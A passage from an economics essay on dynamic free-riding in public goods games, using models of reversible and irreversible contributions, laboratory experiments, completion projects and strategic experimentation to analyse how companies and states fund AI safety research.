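where X is the stock, v(X) is one party's yearly benefit from it, and D is a constant. If a party adds one unit, next year it receives the marginal benefit v′(X). The other N − 1 parties together contribute r + δ − v′(X) more than they otherwise would have. The party also has 1 − δ of its unit left, which it can subtract from its own next contribution. These amounts add up to 1 + r, exactly what a unit spent today must return next year to break even. The rule makes up the difference between what the unit is worth to its contributor and what it costs.

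Suppose five parties have a combined yearly benefit of √X, with r = 0.05 and δ = 0.2 as before. (The benefit must be lower than this at very small stocks, so that no party would contribute alone.) The efficient stock is 4, where the combined marginal benefit of 0.25 equals r + δ. With D = 0.04, each party contributes 0.16 units a year at that stock and gets a yearly benefit of 0.4. The total contribution of 0.8 replaces what depreciation removes.

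Dockner and Nishimura show that this construction works with a positive D only if the parties are patient. In the example, it requires fewer than six parties, but a discount rate of 1 per cent would allow up to 21.

Because each contribution breaks even, a party is indifferent among all the amounts it could give, including zero, and so has no positive reason to follow the equilibrium rule. If its costs were even 1 per cent higher than the others', it would strictly prefer to contribute zero. The nonlinear equilibria with rising marginal costs are more robust in this respect, since a party that contributes 2.4 units a year there would do strictly worse by contributing 2 or 3.

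Dockner and Nishimura's equation for the stock implies a second difficulty. At the efficient level, an extra unit this year leads to 1 + r extra units next year, so any gap between the actual and the efficient stock widens. If the five parties start at 3.9, just below the efficient level of 4, their contributions leave them with 3.895 a year later, and the stock keeps falling until it is a small fraction of 4. The rule can preserve an efficient stock, but it does not raise a smaller stock to that level.

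With a different D, the parties can build up to a stock and then keep it, but in this example the highest such stock is about 1.2. At a discount rate of 1 per cent it would be 4.0, compared with an efficient level of 5.7. The parties still do better by reacting to the stock than by following committed plans, which yield nothing. For a good that starts from very little, as AI safety knowledge did, the improvement is much smaller than one would expect from the efficient steady state.

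### Threats based on past behaviour

Parties that remember who did what can threaten to punish anyone who deviates. A folk theorem shows that such threats can sustain many outcomes in a lasting relationship, including cooperative ones. Gaitsgory and Nitzan (1994), in *A folk theorem for dynamic games*, proved one that applies to Fershtman and Nitzan's setting and supports efficient provision of the good.

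According to Battaglini and colleagues, the theorem uses the overtaking criterion, which ranks one course of action above another if its running total of payoffs eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. A loss far in the future therefore counts as much as an equal gain today, so the theorem does not directly cover a company or government that discounts the future.

In the quadratic example, though, the threat would still deter free-riding at a discount rate of 5 per cent. Suppose the five parties maintain the efficient stock of 83.3 and agree to return permanently to the linear strategy if anyone stops contributing. A party that stops saves at most 5.6 a year until the others notice. From then on it receives the equivalent of at most 35.7 a year instead of 43.1. It would lose by stopping even if the others took fifteen years to notice.

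The five parties might not carry out the threat, because after a breach they would all gain by forgiving it and resuming the efficient plan. A party that foresees this has less to fear from breaching. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge the same weakness in their equilibria, where at some stock levels all the players would prefer to renegotiate.

### Which equilibrium would the parties choose?

Because there are so many equilibria, theory alone does not determine the size of the shortfall. In *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) argue that players who understand the game and can communicate should never end up in the linear equilibrium, because other equilibria are better for everyone. They see climate negotiations as a way to choose a good equilibrium, which needs no outside enforcement once all players expect it.

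De Frutos and Martín-Herrán (2017), in *Selection of a Markov perfect Nash equilibrium*, are less optimistic. In their game, two countries each choose an initial level of emissions, and these choices determine which equilibrium they play afterwards. When pollution starts low, each country gains by choosing higher emissions whatever the other does, so both end up playing the piecewise-linear strategy, which gives them the lowest payoff of the symmetric equilibria. Agreeing beforehand doesn't help, because each country still gains by breaking the agreement. When pollution starts high, the incentive reverses, and they choose the best symmetric equilibrium without any agreement.

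The disagreement is about what happens after a country deviates. In a good equilibrium, a country that emits more than agreed loses if the other keeps to the agreed strategy. In de Frutos and Martín-Herrán's game, it gains because its opening move shifts both countries to a different equilibrium. That gives the deviating country a great deal of influence, and it is unclear why the other would go along. If their reasoning holds, it is less discouraging for safety knowledge than it first appears. High pollution corresponds to a small stock of a public good, so parties that start with little safety knowledge would be in the favourable case.

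Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. De Frutos and Martín-Herrán list twelve works in which nonlinear strategies come closer to the cooperative outcome than linear ones, and five with the opposite result. They also cite a 2017 laboratory experiment on a resource shared by two players, from which Tasneem, Engle-Warnick and Benchekroun concluded that nonlinear equilibria could not be dismissed as irrelevant to how people behave.

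The choice of equilibrium matters more in larger groups. In the quadratic example, two parties maintain 27.1 units with linear strategies and could maintain up to 40.0 with nonlinear ones. The figures are 44.1 and 73.5 for five parties, and 57.1 and 87.7 for ten. Battaglini and colleagues likewise find that the range of possible steady states widens with the number of parties when contributors can take back what they have put in.

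Larger groups can also fall into a trap that Jaakkola and Wagener describe, in which every country emits heavily because the others do, and all of them can be worse off than in the linear equilibrium. These traps exist only where no country could reverse the rise in pollution alone, even by ceasing to emit. A similar collapse could persist among many small contributors to a public good, even though all of them would prefer to rebuild the stock. The trap could not exist if one contributor were large enough to start rebuilding the stock alone.

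## Does it matter whether contributions can be taken back?

Whether contributions can be taken back matters most when every unit costs the same to supply, because the other parties can then undo someone's extra unit in a single step. In the five-party example, rising costs make everyone adjust slowly, and no party would take anything out unless the stock exceeded 150 units. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2014) examines the constant-cost case and finds that if nobody can withdraw a contribution, the possible steady states converge on a single one as depreciation approaches zero. If contributors can withdraw, a range of inefficient steady states remains possible at any rate of depreciation.

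Only some contributions to AI safety can be taken back. A developer can reclaim computing power it has lent to a shared project, but it cannot recall an evaluation method it has published.

### The same game with and without withdrawals

The version of the game that Battaglini and colleagues later tested in the laboratory illustrates the difference with numbers. Each of three players receives 20 units per round and splits them between private use and a shared stock, which does not depreciate. A player gives up a payoff of 1 for each unit contributed, and a stock of G gives each player 4√G in every round, the same benefit as in the static example. With a discount factor of 0.75 per round, a benefit of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4.

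One more unit in the stock gives each player 2/√G per round, which is worth 8/√G in total if the unit stays permanently. It is worth three times as much to the group, so the efficient stock is 576, where 24/√G = 1. A player with no partners would stop at a stock of 64, where 8/√G = 1.

In the reversible version, each player may take out up to a third of the stock and spend it on itself. In the equilibrium that Battaglini and colleagues use as their prediction, the players build a stock of 7.1 in the first round and keep it there. If one player then adds an extra unit, it gains 0.75 from the unit in that round. The unit could serve all three players indefinitely, but in the next round they all want the stock back at 7.1, so they take the unit out and share it. The contributor's third is worth 0.25 after discounting, which brings its total gain to 1, exactly what it gave up to add the unit.

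With five players the contributor would recover only a fifth, and the predicted stock is 5.5.

If nobody can take anything out, the players would not stop at 7.1. An extra unit would give its contributor 0.75 in every round from then on, which is worth 3 and costs only 1, so somebody would supply it. For the same reason, they would not stop at any stock below 64. At 64, a permanent unit is worth exactly what it costs, so contributions end.

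Three players with committed plans would also stop at 64, so irreversibility removes the dynamic part of the shortfall in the long-run stock. The static part remains, and it is still large because 64 is a ninth of 576, just as 4 was a ninth of 36 in the static example.

Making contributions irreversible does not remove the delay. In the irreversible equilibrium, once the stock G is above 7.1, the three players together add ½(8 − √G)² units in the next round. That comes to 4.5 units at a stock of 25, 2 units at 36 and half a unit at 49, so each player still gives less when the stock is larger. At a stock of 25, an extra unit brings its contributor 0.4 in the current round. It also leads the players together to add 0.3 less in the next round, which saves the contributor 0.1 and leaves the stock 0.7 higher. The saving and the higher stock are together worth 0.6 after discounting, so the unit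 again just repays its cost. Because no player gains by contributing faster, the stock rises slowly towards 64 without ever reaching it.

The table compares the outcomes. The payoff is the discounted value of one player's benefits minus its contributions, starting from an empty stock.

| | Stock after ten rounds | Long-run stock | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient plan | 576 | 576 | 149.6 |
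| Committed plans | 64 | 64 | 106.0 |
| Stock-dependent, irreversible | 43.6 | 64 | 78.2 |
| Stock-dependent, reversible | 7.1 | 7.1 | 40.3 |

In the reversible game, dynamic free-riding accounts for only a tenth of the missing stock but three-fifths of the lost payoff, because the units between 7.1 and 64 are far more valuable than those above 64. In the irreversible game, dynamic free-riding doesn't reduce the long-run stock, but delay alone accounts for about two-fifths of the lost payoff. These players discount the future steeply, and more patient players would lose less from each round of delay.

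The prediction of 7.1 for the reversible game is the lowest of a range. Nunnari (2012), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the theory, shows that any steady state from 7.1 to 64 can be supported by strategies under which starting a round with a larger stock never leads to a smaller stock in the next round than starting with less would. Irreversibility eliminates the worse outcomes in this range without adding better ones. For the reversible game without that restriction on strategies, Battaglini and colleagues' 2012 working paper constructs equilibria in which the stock swings above and below its steady state before settling, and one in which it alternates between two levels for ever.

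### What depreciation brings back

When a stock depreciates, contributors can undo someone's extra unit without withdrawing anything, by replacing less of what is lost. A ban on withdrawals has an effect only when they would like the stock to shrink faster than it depreciates.

Let f be the discount factor, δ the rate of depreciation and B′(G) one party's marginal benefit per round. Nunnari gives these conditions for the steady states:

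- Efficient level: B′(G) = [1 − f(1 − δ)]/n
- One party alone: B′(G) = 1 − f(1 − δ)
- Highest steady state with withdrawals: B′(G) = 1 − f(1 − δ/n)
- Lowest steady state with withdrawals: B′(G) = 1 − f(1 − δ)/n

The result for the lowest steady state again assumes strategies that never turn a larger stock into a smaller one. For the irreversible case, the thesis constructs one equilibrium, in which contributions taper smoothly to zero at the stock that one party would maintain alone. The results below are for three players and a discount factor of 0.75.

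| Depreciation per round | Range with withdrawals | Constructed equilibrium without withdrawals | One party alone | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 to 64 | 64 | 64 | 576 |
| 1% | 7.1 to 62.7 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 543 |
| 5% | 6.9 to 58.0 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 436 |
| 20% | 6.3 to 44.4 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 225 |

The protection weakens quickly as depreciation rises. Depreciation of only 1 per cent lowers the constructed steady state from 64 to 46.5. At 20 per cent, the steady state is less than half of what one party would maintain alone. Much of the dynamic problem has then returned, even though nobody can take contributions back.

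Battaglini and colleagues note in a presentation of the theory that other equilibria may also exist when depreciation is high. In the last row of the table, the players could settle anywhere from 11.1 to 44.4 without withdrawing anything. If the whole stock wore out every round, the two versions of the game would be almost the same, because there would be nothing left to withdraw.

The 2014 article has a more hopeful result. At any positive rate of depreciation, the highest irreversible steady state approaches the efficient level as contributors become more patient. With depreciation of 20 per cent, that steady state is 20 per cent of the efficient level at a discount factor of 0.75, 50 per cent at 0.95 and 83 per cent at 0.99. The result helps little when the stock depreciates very slowly. With no depreciation and this benefit curve, greater patience raises the steady state and the efficient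 level in the same proportion, so the steady state remains a ninth of the efficient level.

### What students did in the laboratory

For their 2016 experiment, Battaglini and colleagues recruited 129 students at the California Institute of Technology and Columbia University. Groups of three received 20 units each per round, and groups of five received 16 each. After every round, a die roll ended the game with a probability of 25 per cent, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.75. Each student played ten games, each in a new group, and could see what every member had contributed. In half of the sessions, students could withdraw up to an equal share of the stock, and in the other half they could only add to it.

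| Group | Median stock, rounds 9 to 11 | Predicted after ten rounds | Efficient plan after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, reversible | 16 | 7.1 | 576 |
| Five players, reversible | 26 | 5.5 | 800 |
| Three players, irreversible | 306 | 43.6 | 576 |
| Five players, irreversible | 350 | 42.2 | 800 |

Banning withdrawals increased the stock, as predicted, but by much more than predicted. In groups of three, the stock was about 19 times as large with the ban as without it, compared with a predicted 6 times. The figures for groups that could withdraw are less certain than the others because few of their games lasted nine rounds. They come from 17 observations for groups of three and 15 for groups of five, and some of these are from successive rounds of the same game.

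Groups in both games contributed far more at first than the theory predicts. Three-person groups in the reversible game had a median stock of 29 units after one round and 39.5 after two. Then they began to take units out, and the median fell to 20 in the third round. Withdrawals made up 28 per cent of all decisions in groups of three and 36 per cent in groups of five. In the irreversible game, the median three-person group had 92 units after two rounds, which was above the level at which the theory predicts that contributions will end. The students kept contributing, though less each round. Experience did not bring them closer to the prediction. Stocks were higher in the last five irreversible games than in the first five, and barely changed in the reversible games.

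Battaglini and colleagues compare these results with experiments in which people repeatedly play a static public goods game, where contributions typically fall to between 10 and 20 per cent of the efficient level after ten rounds. Reversible stocks ended at about 2 per cent of the efficient level and irreversible ones at about 50 per cent. Taken at face value, these results mean that durability makes free-riding worse if people can withdraw and milder if they cannot. But in most of the static experiments a selfish player would give nothing, which is not true here, so the percentages reflect different incentives to free-ride. The 50 per cent is also measured against what a group could have built in ten rounds. For groups of five, the efficient stock is eventually 1,600, and 350 is only 22 per cent of that.

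At a given stock, the students contributed more if their group's average contribution had been higher in the previous round, and less if the contributions had been uneven, as they would be if someone was free-riding. A one-unit rise in the previous average went with about 1.3 more units from each student in the irreversible game and about a quarter of a unit more in the reversible game. Conditional cooperators, who gave more after others had given more, made up 79 per cent of the students in the irreversible sessions but only 27 per cent in the reversible sessions. Battaglini and colleagues could not explain this difference.

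They also ran a separate test with 54 other students. Each game lasted one round, and its payoff included the value the remaining stock would have had in later rounds under the predicted reversible equilibrium. Students whose choices depended only on the stock should have behaved as they would in the full game, but without later rounds they could not reward or punish one another. At intermediate stocks, students contributed similar amounts in both games. At a stock of 35, students in groups of three withdrew an average of 7.5 units each in the one-round game but added 4.2 each in the full game. This suggests some cooperation based on past behaviour in the full game, although only a small minority of its groups ever reached that stock.

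The experiment is weak evidence of how much AI companies or states would contribute. The students earned $20 to $50 in an hour or two, had equal stakes, knew exactly what each unit was worth and could not talk to one another. Companies and states can negotiate, and they differ greatly in size and in what they stand to gain. Their safety knowledge also becomes less useful over time, unlike the stock in the experiment. The direction of the effect is more credible than its magnitude, because the effect appeared in both group sizes and in each of the first ten rounds.

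### Why threats work better when players can withdraw

Irreversible contributions no longer have a theoretical advantage if players can respond to past behaviour. Battaglini and colleagues show that a threat to withdraw can sustain a nearly efficient stock. Suppose the three players agree to maintain 520 units, and to reduce the stock permanently to 7.1 as soon as anyone breaks the agreement. A player that complies gets 91.2 per round, which is worth about 365 in total. Its most profitable breach is to take out its third of the stock, 173 units. All three players then remove almost everything that is left, and each gets only 10.7 per round from then on. Including the player's share of this later withdrawal, the breach is worth slightly less than 365, so no player gains by breaking the agreement. To protect the full 576 units, the players would need a discount factor of at least 0.80.

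When nobody can withdraw contributions, the players can punish someone who stops contributing only by stopping too, and the defector still benefits from the existing stock. As the stock grows, fewer future contributions remain to withhold, so the threat weakens. If the players knew which contribution was the last, nobody could be punished for skipping it, so a player would make it only if it was worth its cost to that player alone. That holds only up to a stock of 64. To go beyond 64, the players must keep adding smaller and smaller amounts, with no last contribution. Battaglini and colleagues apply a theorem by Matthews (2013) to show that no such arrangement can be fully efficient, however patient the players are.

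The theorem still allows players to get close to the efficient level. Suppose each player adds one small unit per round as long as the others do. A player that stops saves 1 per round, worth 4 in total after discounting. But the stock falls behind by 1 unit in the current round, 4 in the next, 7 in the one after that, and so on, for a discounted total of 40 units. Continuing is therefore better as long as a unit brings the player at least 0.1 per round, which is true up to a stock of 400. That is 69 per cent of the efficient level. When withdrawals are possible, players can protect 520 units, or 90 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same threat to stop would take them to 93 per cent.

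The two kinds of strategy lead to opposite predictions. If players respond only to the stock, irreversible contributions should produce a larger stock, whereas if they coordinate on the best possible threats, reversible contributions should produce a larger one. In the laboratory, reversible groups ended up near 7.1, far from 520, which supports the first prediction. But the irreversible median of 306 is much too high for that prediction and is within the range that a threat to stop contributing could sustain.

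Complicated agreements may have been too hard for the students to coordinate. Battaglini and colleagues cite Vespa's (2016) experiment on a shared resource, which suggests that cooperation that depends on players' past actions may be feasible when players choose between two actions but not when they have three. An AI company has far more options when it decides how many people, how much computing power and which findings to share.

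### Which safety contributions can be taken back?

In their working paper, Battaglini and colleagues call a public good reversible if contributors can take for themselves part of what has accumulated. A bridge is irreversible because nobody can turn it back into the money that paid for it, while a shared forest is reversible because people can carry wood out of it. Whether a community can stop them depends partly on technology. The same criterion separates the main kinds of contribution to AI safety.

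| Contribution | What the contributor can take back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings and methods | Nothing, once others have copies | The knowledge, until it becomes obsolete |
| Released code and test data | Future updates and maintenance | Existing copies, which may lose usefulness faster |
| Hosted tools and access to models | Access, at short notice | Results that users have already obtained |
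| Computing power lent to a project | All capacity not yet used | Results of completed work |
| Staff assigned to shared work | Their future time and much of their expertise | Whatever they have written down |

Published findings come closest to the irreversible model, but they depreciate as safety methods stop working on newer AI systems. The sooner this happens, the less irreversibility protects contributions. If it takes decades, contributors have little reason to fear that others will let the stock of knowledge run down. But if methods lose a fifth of their usefulness every year, others can undo much of a contribution by not replacing what becomes obsolete.

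Computing power is the clearest example of a reversible contribution, because its owner can move it straight from a shared safety project to training a commercial model. Staff are harder to classify. A company that closes a safety team saves future salaries but recovers none of the past ones, and the team's publications remain available. Closing the team withdraws a contribution only to the extent that others relied on the team itself, for example to run tests for them. Otherwise the company has just stopped contributing.

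The reversible model exaggerates one danger, because it lets each player withdraw a share of the whole stock, including what others contributed. A company that lends chips to a joint project does not usually have to fear that its partners will take them. But the partners could still respond to the loan by withdrawing their own chips, which would leave the project no larger than before.

Access to tools also differs from the laboratory game in who can be punished. The students could punish a free rider only by contributing less, which hurt the whole group. The owner of a hosted evaluation tool can shut out one user and keep serving the rest, so the threat is easier to carry out. Shutting a user out would also make the tool less of a public good.

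A promise never to reduce one's safety budget restricts future contributions, which is different from making past contributions irreversible. Experiments suggest that such promises can backfire. In *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, Gallier and Sturm (2021) required each person's contribution to a static public good to be at least as large as their previous one, or strictly larger. Participants gave less at the start because they feared being locked into high contributions while others free-rode, and later increases did not make up for the loss.

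*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) tested a similar rule with 368 participants in groups of four, and the rule again failed to raise contributions. Without the ratchet rule, splitting each round's contribution into five smaller decisions raised average contributions from 31.5 to 59.5 out of 100. Participants could not take back what they had given earlier in the round, but they risked only a little at a time before seeing what the others did. A developer that releases its safety tools in stages limits its risk in the same way.

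Many safety methods need both lasting knowledge and resources that can be withdrawn. A published test for dangerous abilities protects nobody until someone with staff, computing power and access to the model runs it. If a developer withdraws its staff or cuts off access to its model, the knowledge survives, but much of the protection it provided can disappear at once.

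## What changes when the benefit depends on an uncertain breakthrough?

The models so far assume that every addition to the stock helps a little, but some research is useful mainly when it is finished, and some may never work. If a project produces benefits only on completion, one party's progress can lead the others to work harder, which reverses dynamic free-riding. Each party also has a reason to let the others find out whether an approach works when nobody knows in advance.

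### Projects that pay off on completion

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, analysed a project that two partners build by taking turns to contribute. Neither can recover what it has put in, and no contract binds them. Each partner weighs the cost of its next contribution against what it can still gain, so the other's past payments do not oblige it to do its share. The game has only one equilibrium path, on which the partners may fail to complete a project that is worth more than it costs. In a second version, the partners make pledges and pay only if these cover the whole cost. The outcome is then efficient, because no one risks paying for an unfinished project. Pledges are easier to apply to money than to research, where people spend their time before anyone knows whether the work will be finished.

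Contributing little by little over many rounds can reduce free-riding if each party continues only when the others have contributed. Georgiadis (2014), in *Projects and Team Dynamics*, credits Marx and Matthews (2000), along with Admati and Perry, with formalising this idea.

Suppose two parties need 20 units to finish a project. Each unit costs its contributor 1 and gives each party a lasting benefit worth 0.6. Completion gives each party a further 3, which is the jump in benefit. The finished project costs 20 and is worth 30 to the two parties together.

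If the parties can contribute only once, they contribute nothing, because completion would require at least one of them to supply 10 units or more. A party that supplies 10 units gets back 6 from those units and 3 from completion, so it loses 1 compared with giving nothing.

With two rounds, they can finish. Each supplies 5 units per round, and both stop if either skips the first round. In the second round, a party pays 5 and gets back 6, with 3 from its own units and 3 from completion. In the first round, it pays 5 and gets back only 3, but it also makes possible a second round worth 4 to it. Each party gains 5 overall, whereas a party that skipped the first round would gain only 3, from the other's 5 units. The threat to stop is credible because neither party would supply the remaining 15 units alone, which would cost it 15 and return 12. A party also gains nothing by skipping the second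 round if the other then waits for it to supply the missing 5 units, which it would still find worthwhile.

The jump makes the last contribution worthwhile. Without it, a party would contribute 5 in the final round and get back only 3, so the parties would need an arrangement with no last contribution, like the ever-smaller additions in the irreversible game. With a jump of 4 or more, they could finish in a single round.

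### Why effort can rise as completion nears

Georgiadis studies a team whose members choose their effort continuously and see how close the project is to completion. They each receive a fixed reward, but only when the project is finished. Because members discount the future, they work harder as the reward draws nearer. If one member makes progress today, the others will therefore do more tomorrow. Georgiadis credits Yildirim (2006) and Kessing (2007) with showing earlier that contributions to such projects reinforce one another over time, even when one party's work does not make another's more productive. He contrasts this with Fershtman and Nitzan's model, in which the parties benefit throughout the project.

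Georgiadis's model includes random setbacks and lucky breaks. Without them, and without depreciation, a simple case can be solved by hand. Let y be the number of units still missing, P the reward to each of n parties, u each party's yearly contribution and u²/2 its cost. If V(y) is the value of the game to one party, then

rV = −u²/2 + u × nu = (n − ½)u²

since a party contributes until its marginal cost, u, equals the value of being one unit closer to the end. Differentiating this equation shows that each unit of progress raises every party's yearly contribution by r/(2n − 1). At the moment of completion V equals P, which gives

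u = √(2rP/(2n − 1)) − ry/(2n − 1)

Under committed plans, the parties end with the same effort, because at the last moment there is no later work left to influence. But their effort falls by r/n for each missing unit, which is a steeper decline:

u = √(2rP/(2n − 1)) − ry/n

The table shows yearly contributions per party for two parties, a reward of 100 each and a discount rate of 5 per cent.

| Units still missing | Efficient plan | Responding to progress | Committed plans | One party alone |
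|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.66 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 2.41 | 1.33 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| Almost none | 3.16 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 3.16 |
| Longest project started | 126 | 110 | 73 | 63 |

Parties that respond to progress work harder than committed ones until the very end, whereas in Fershtman and Nitzan's linear equilibrium they work less hard. They also take on projects that are 50% longer. Each unit that one party adds leads the other to do some of its work sooner, which is an extra return on contributing. Both groups still free-ride and do less than would be efficient. Even parties that respond to progress never start a project of 120 units, although it would be worth the effort.

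Adding parties can also make each one contribute more when the project is far from complete. In the same example, with 100 units missing, each party contributes 0.50 units a year if there are five parties and 0.16 if there are two. With 30 units missing, each contributes 0.89 if there are five and 1.33 if there are two. Georgiadis finds this pattern in general. A larger team can finish sooner, which raises the present value of the reward, and this matters most when much of the work remains. Near the end, there is little time left to save, and the temptation to leave the work to others is stronger.

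Georgiadis shows that his main findings still hold if the project also yields some benefit before it is finished. The important condition is that the reward for completion is large enough to make further work more attractive as the end approaches.

### Waiting for others to test an approach

Progress is much harder to see when an approach may never work. Economists call this problem strategic experimentation and study it with a bandit model, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each party divides its time between a safe option with a known return and a risky option that may be good or worthless for everybody. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) gives the example of health authorities that try a new drug on some of their patients and learn from one another's results.

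The parties in this model share only information, not the payoffs from their work. This is enough to cause free-riding, because a party can learn from the others' tests without giving up its own safe return.

Let the safe option be worth s a year. A good risky option is worth g a year on average, but its value comes in occasional large successes. A party working on it full-time averages λ successes a year. A bad risky option never succeeds. The first success by anyone proves to everyone that the option is good. Until then, each year without a success makes everyone more pessimistic.

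Suppose that s = 1, g = 2, λ = 0.1 and the discount rate r is 0.05. If p is the probability that the approach works, a year of testing costs a party 1 − 2p in lost safe returns. It also brings a chance of roughly 0.1p of a first success, after which the party earns 2 a year instead of 1 for ever. That improvement is worth 1/0.05, or 20, so the expected gain is 2p. A lone party stops when the cost equals the gain:

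1 − 2p = 2p, which gives p = 25 per cent

For five parties working as one, a first success is worth five times as much, so the group should continue until 1 − 2p = 10p, or p = 8.3 per cent. Keller and colleagues give the general rule for N cooperating parties, writing μ for r/λ:

p = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

When the five parties act separately and all follow the same strategy, they stop once their belief falls to 25 per cent, as a lone party would. If strategies depend only on the current belief, this is the only such equilibrium. The next table assumes everyone starts with a belief of 50 per cent. A party-year is one party's full-time work for a year.

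| | One party alone | Five acting separately | Five cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at which testing ends | 25% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Total testing without success | 11 party-years | 11 party-years | 24 party-years |
| Chance of giving up on an approach that works | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| Years until the belief falls to 30% | 8.5 | 38 | 1.7 |
| Expected yearly payoff per party | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.36 |

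The delay is worse than the early stop. At a belief of 40 per cent, a lone party would still test full-time, while each of the five spends only about 12 per cent of its time on testing, so together they test less than one party would alone. As the belief approaches 25 per cent, testing slows so much that the belief never quite reaches that point. Each party gains only about a fifth as much from having four partners as it would if they all cooperated.

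This is dynamic free-riding in which a shared belief about whether the breakthrough is possible replaces the stock of knowledge. A failed test informs everyone, but it also makes the other parties more pessimistic, so they test less later. When one party holds back from testing, the others stay hopeful and keep testing.

The parties can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues find that the more evenly the parties share the testing once it has become a burden, the faster they learn. But if they swap roles only a limited number of times, one party must test last, and it has no reason to go beyond 25 per cent. To test more than that, they need to alternate without end, in ever-shorter turns. If one party skips its turn, the shared belief stays too high for the next party to begin, and this delay punishes the party that skipped. By alternating this way, the group can do nearly the efficient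 amount of testing, though still too slowly.

An earlier model by Bolton and Harris (1999) gives a more favourable result. In it, good and bad news arrives continuously and never fully settles the question. A party may test a little longer than it would alone, because an encouraging result could persuade others to test more, and it would learn from their results. Keller and colleagues call this the encouragement effect. It is absent from their own model because a single success settles the question for everyone, leaving the pioneer nothing to learn from those who follow. Whether the effect can arise in safety research thus depends on whether early results are suggestive or decisive.

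Parties with good alternatives have less reason to test. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) gave two players different safe returns and found that, if the difference is large enough, an equilibrium exists in which each player stops testing at its own cut-off belief. The player with the higher safe return tests less. They suggest that this may help explain why innovations often come from startups rather than market leaders. By the same reasoning, an AI company with a profitable product and adequate safety methods might leave unproven methods to universities. However, the model does not include the extra staff and computing power that could make the company better at testing them.

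### Why partners put off joint work

If a success benefits everyone directly, the parties free-ride on the result as well as on the information. In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) studied a joint project of this kind in which partners cannot see one another's effort. According to *Projects with Uncertain Requirements and Deadlines*, which uses a similar set-up, costs in their model rise in proportion to effort and the project may be impossible. Bonatti and Hörner found that the partners do too little and procrastinate. As long as the project has not succeeded, their effort keeps falling but never stops completely, and the expected delay grows with the number of partners.

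A simpler case, in which everyone knows the project can succeed, shows why partners delay. Suppose a party working full-time has a success rate of 0.2 a year, so success would take five years on average. A year of full-time work costs 1, success gives every party 10, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. A lone party would work full-time.

If the two parties behave alike, each works only a quarter of the time. When the other works that much, a party's position is worth 5 even if it does nothing. Success would raise that value to 10, so at a success rate of 0.2 a year, a year of the party's own work is worth 1, which equals its cost. The party would do better to wait if the other worked more than this, and to work if the other worked less.

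The same balance holds in larger groups. However many partners a party has, their combined work must equal a quarter of one party's full-time work. In a group of five, each member has four partners, so each works a sixteenth of the time.

| Number of parties | Share of time each works | Expected wait for success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 years |
| 2 | 25% | 10 years |
| 5 | 6% | 16 years |
| 10 | 3% | 18 years |

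Doubt about whether the project can succeed adds to the problem, because each year without success lowers the value of further work.

Bonatti and Hörner show that deadlines help, but better monitoring does not necessarily help. Monitoring can backfire because partners who see that someone has done little don't take the lack of success as bad news about the project. They stay hopeful and do more later, so the person who did little benefits from being observed.

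A deadline works by preventing the parties from putting off the work. If the two parties in the example lost the project after three years, both would work full-time from the start, and the chance of success within three years would rise from 26 to 70 per cent. Their own expected payoffs would hardly change, because the 30 per cent risk of ending up with nothing would offset the gain in speed. In this simple case, a deadline mainly benefits outsiders who need the result soon. It would also have to be binding, because after three years both parties would want to extend it.

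### Random changes in costs and in the stock

Uncertainty does not always affect free-riding. Ferrari, Riedel and Steg (2018), in *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty*, studied parties that divide their wealth between private consumption and permanent contributions to a public good. The price of private consumption fluctuates randomly. For one standard type of preferences, they could calculate the ratio of the equilibrium stock to the efficient one:

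(α + β) / (nα + β)

Here α measures how much a party values private consumption and β how much it values the public good. If α and β are equal, two parties reach two-thirds of the efficient stock and five reach one-third. The ratio does not depend on the size of the price fluctuations or on whether parties can freely withdraw their contributions. Uncertainty and irreversibility may make investors more cautious, but here they affect the equilibrium and the efficient plan in the same proportion.

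This result is compatible with Battaglini and colleagues' finding that irreversibility makes a large difference, because Ferrari and colleagues' players commit to their plans. They may respond to price changes, but not to another player's departure from its plan, so dynamic free-riding cannot arise whether or not contributions are reversible. The result shows that the static part of the shortfall can be independent of risk and irreversibility. It does not cover doubt about whether research will work, because every contribution in the model adds to the public good with certainty.

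Kwon (2019), in *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty*, models two players who contribute to a common stock that tends to decline and also fluctuates at random. Each can add any amount at a constant cost per unit. A lone player would add just enough to keep the stock from falling below a certain threshold. Two identical players start contributing at the same threshold, but so gradually that the stock can fall well below it. Each ends up with the same payoff it would have had alone, despite the other's contributions.

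Differences between the players can help. If their costs or benefits differ enough to give them different thresholds, the gradual equilibrium disappears. Kwon constructs other equilibria in which, over a range of stock levels, one player restores the stock in a single step and the other lets it do so. The players in the joint project above would gain from a similar asymmetry, because the expected wait would fall from ten years to five if one of them were certain to do all the work.

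### Which safety research resembles each case?

The completion model may suit work that provides little protection until it is finished. A mathematical proof that a program has some security property gives no guarantee while a step is missing, and a shared secure facility for testing dangerous models cannot open half-built. If the model applies, visible progress on such projects should attract more effort, and the greatest danger is that a long project never starts. But the model may not fit even these examples, because an unfinished proof may still produce useful tools, and a facility can begin with simpler tests.

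Most evaluations seem closer to the earlier models, in which benefits build gradually. A test for one dangerous ability is useful even if nobody has written a test for another.

Strategic experimentation models fit new alignment methods most naturally, because nobody knows in advance whether a method will work and a published result informs everyone. In Keller and colleagues' model, a single success settles whether a method works, but it is less clear that it would for alignment. Safety methods can become obsolete, so evidence could remain partial for years, as in Bolton and Harris's model, which leaves room for the encouragement effect.

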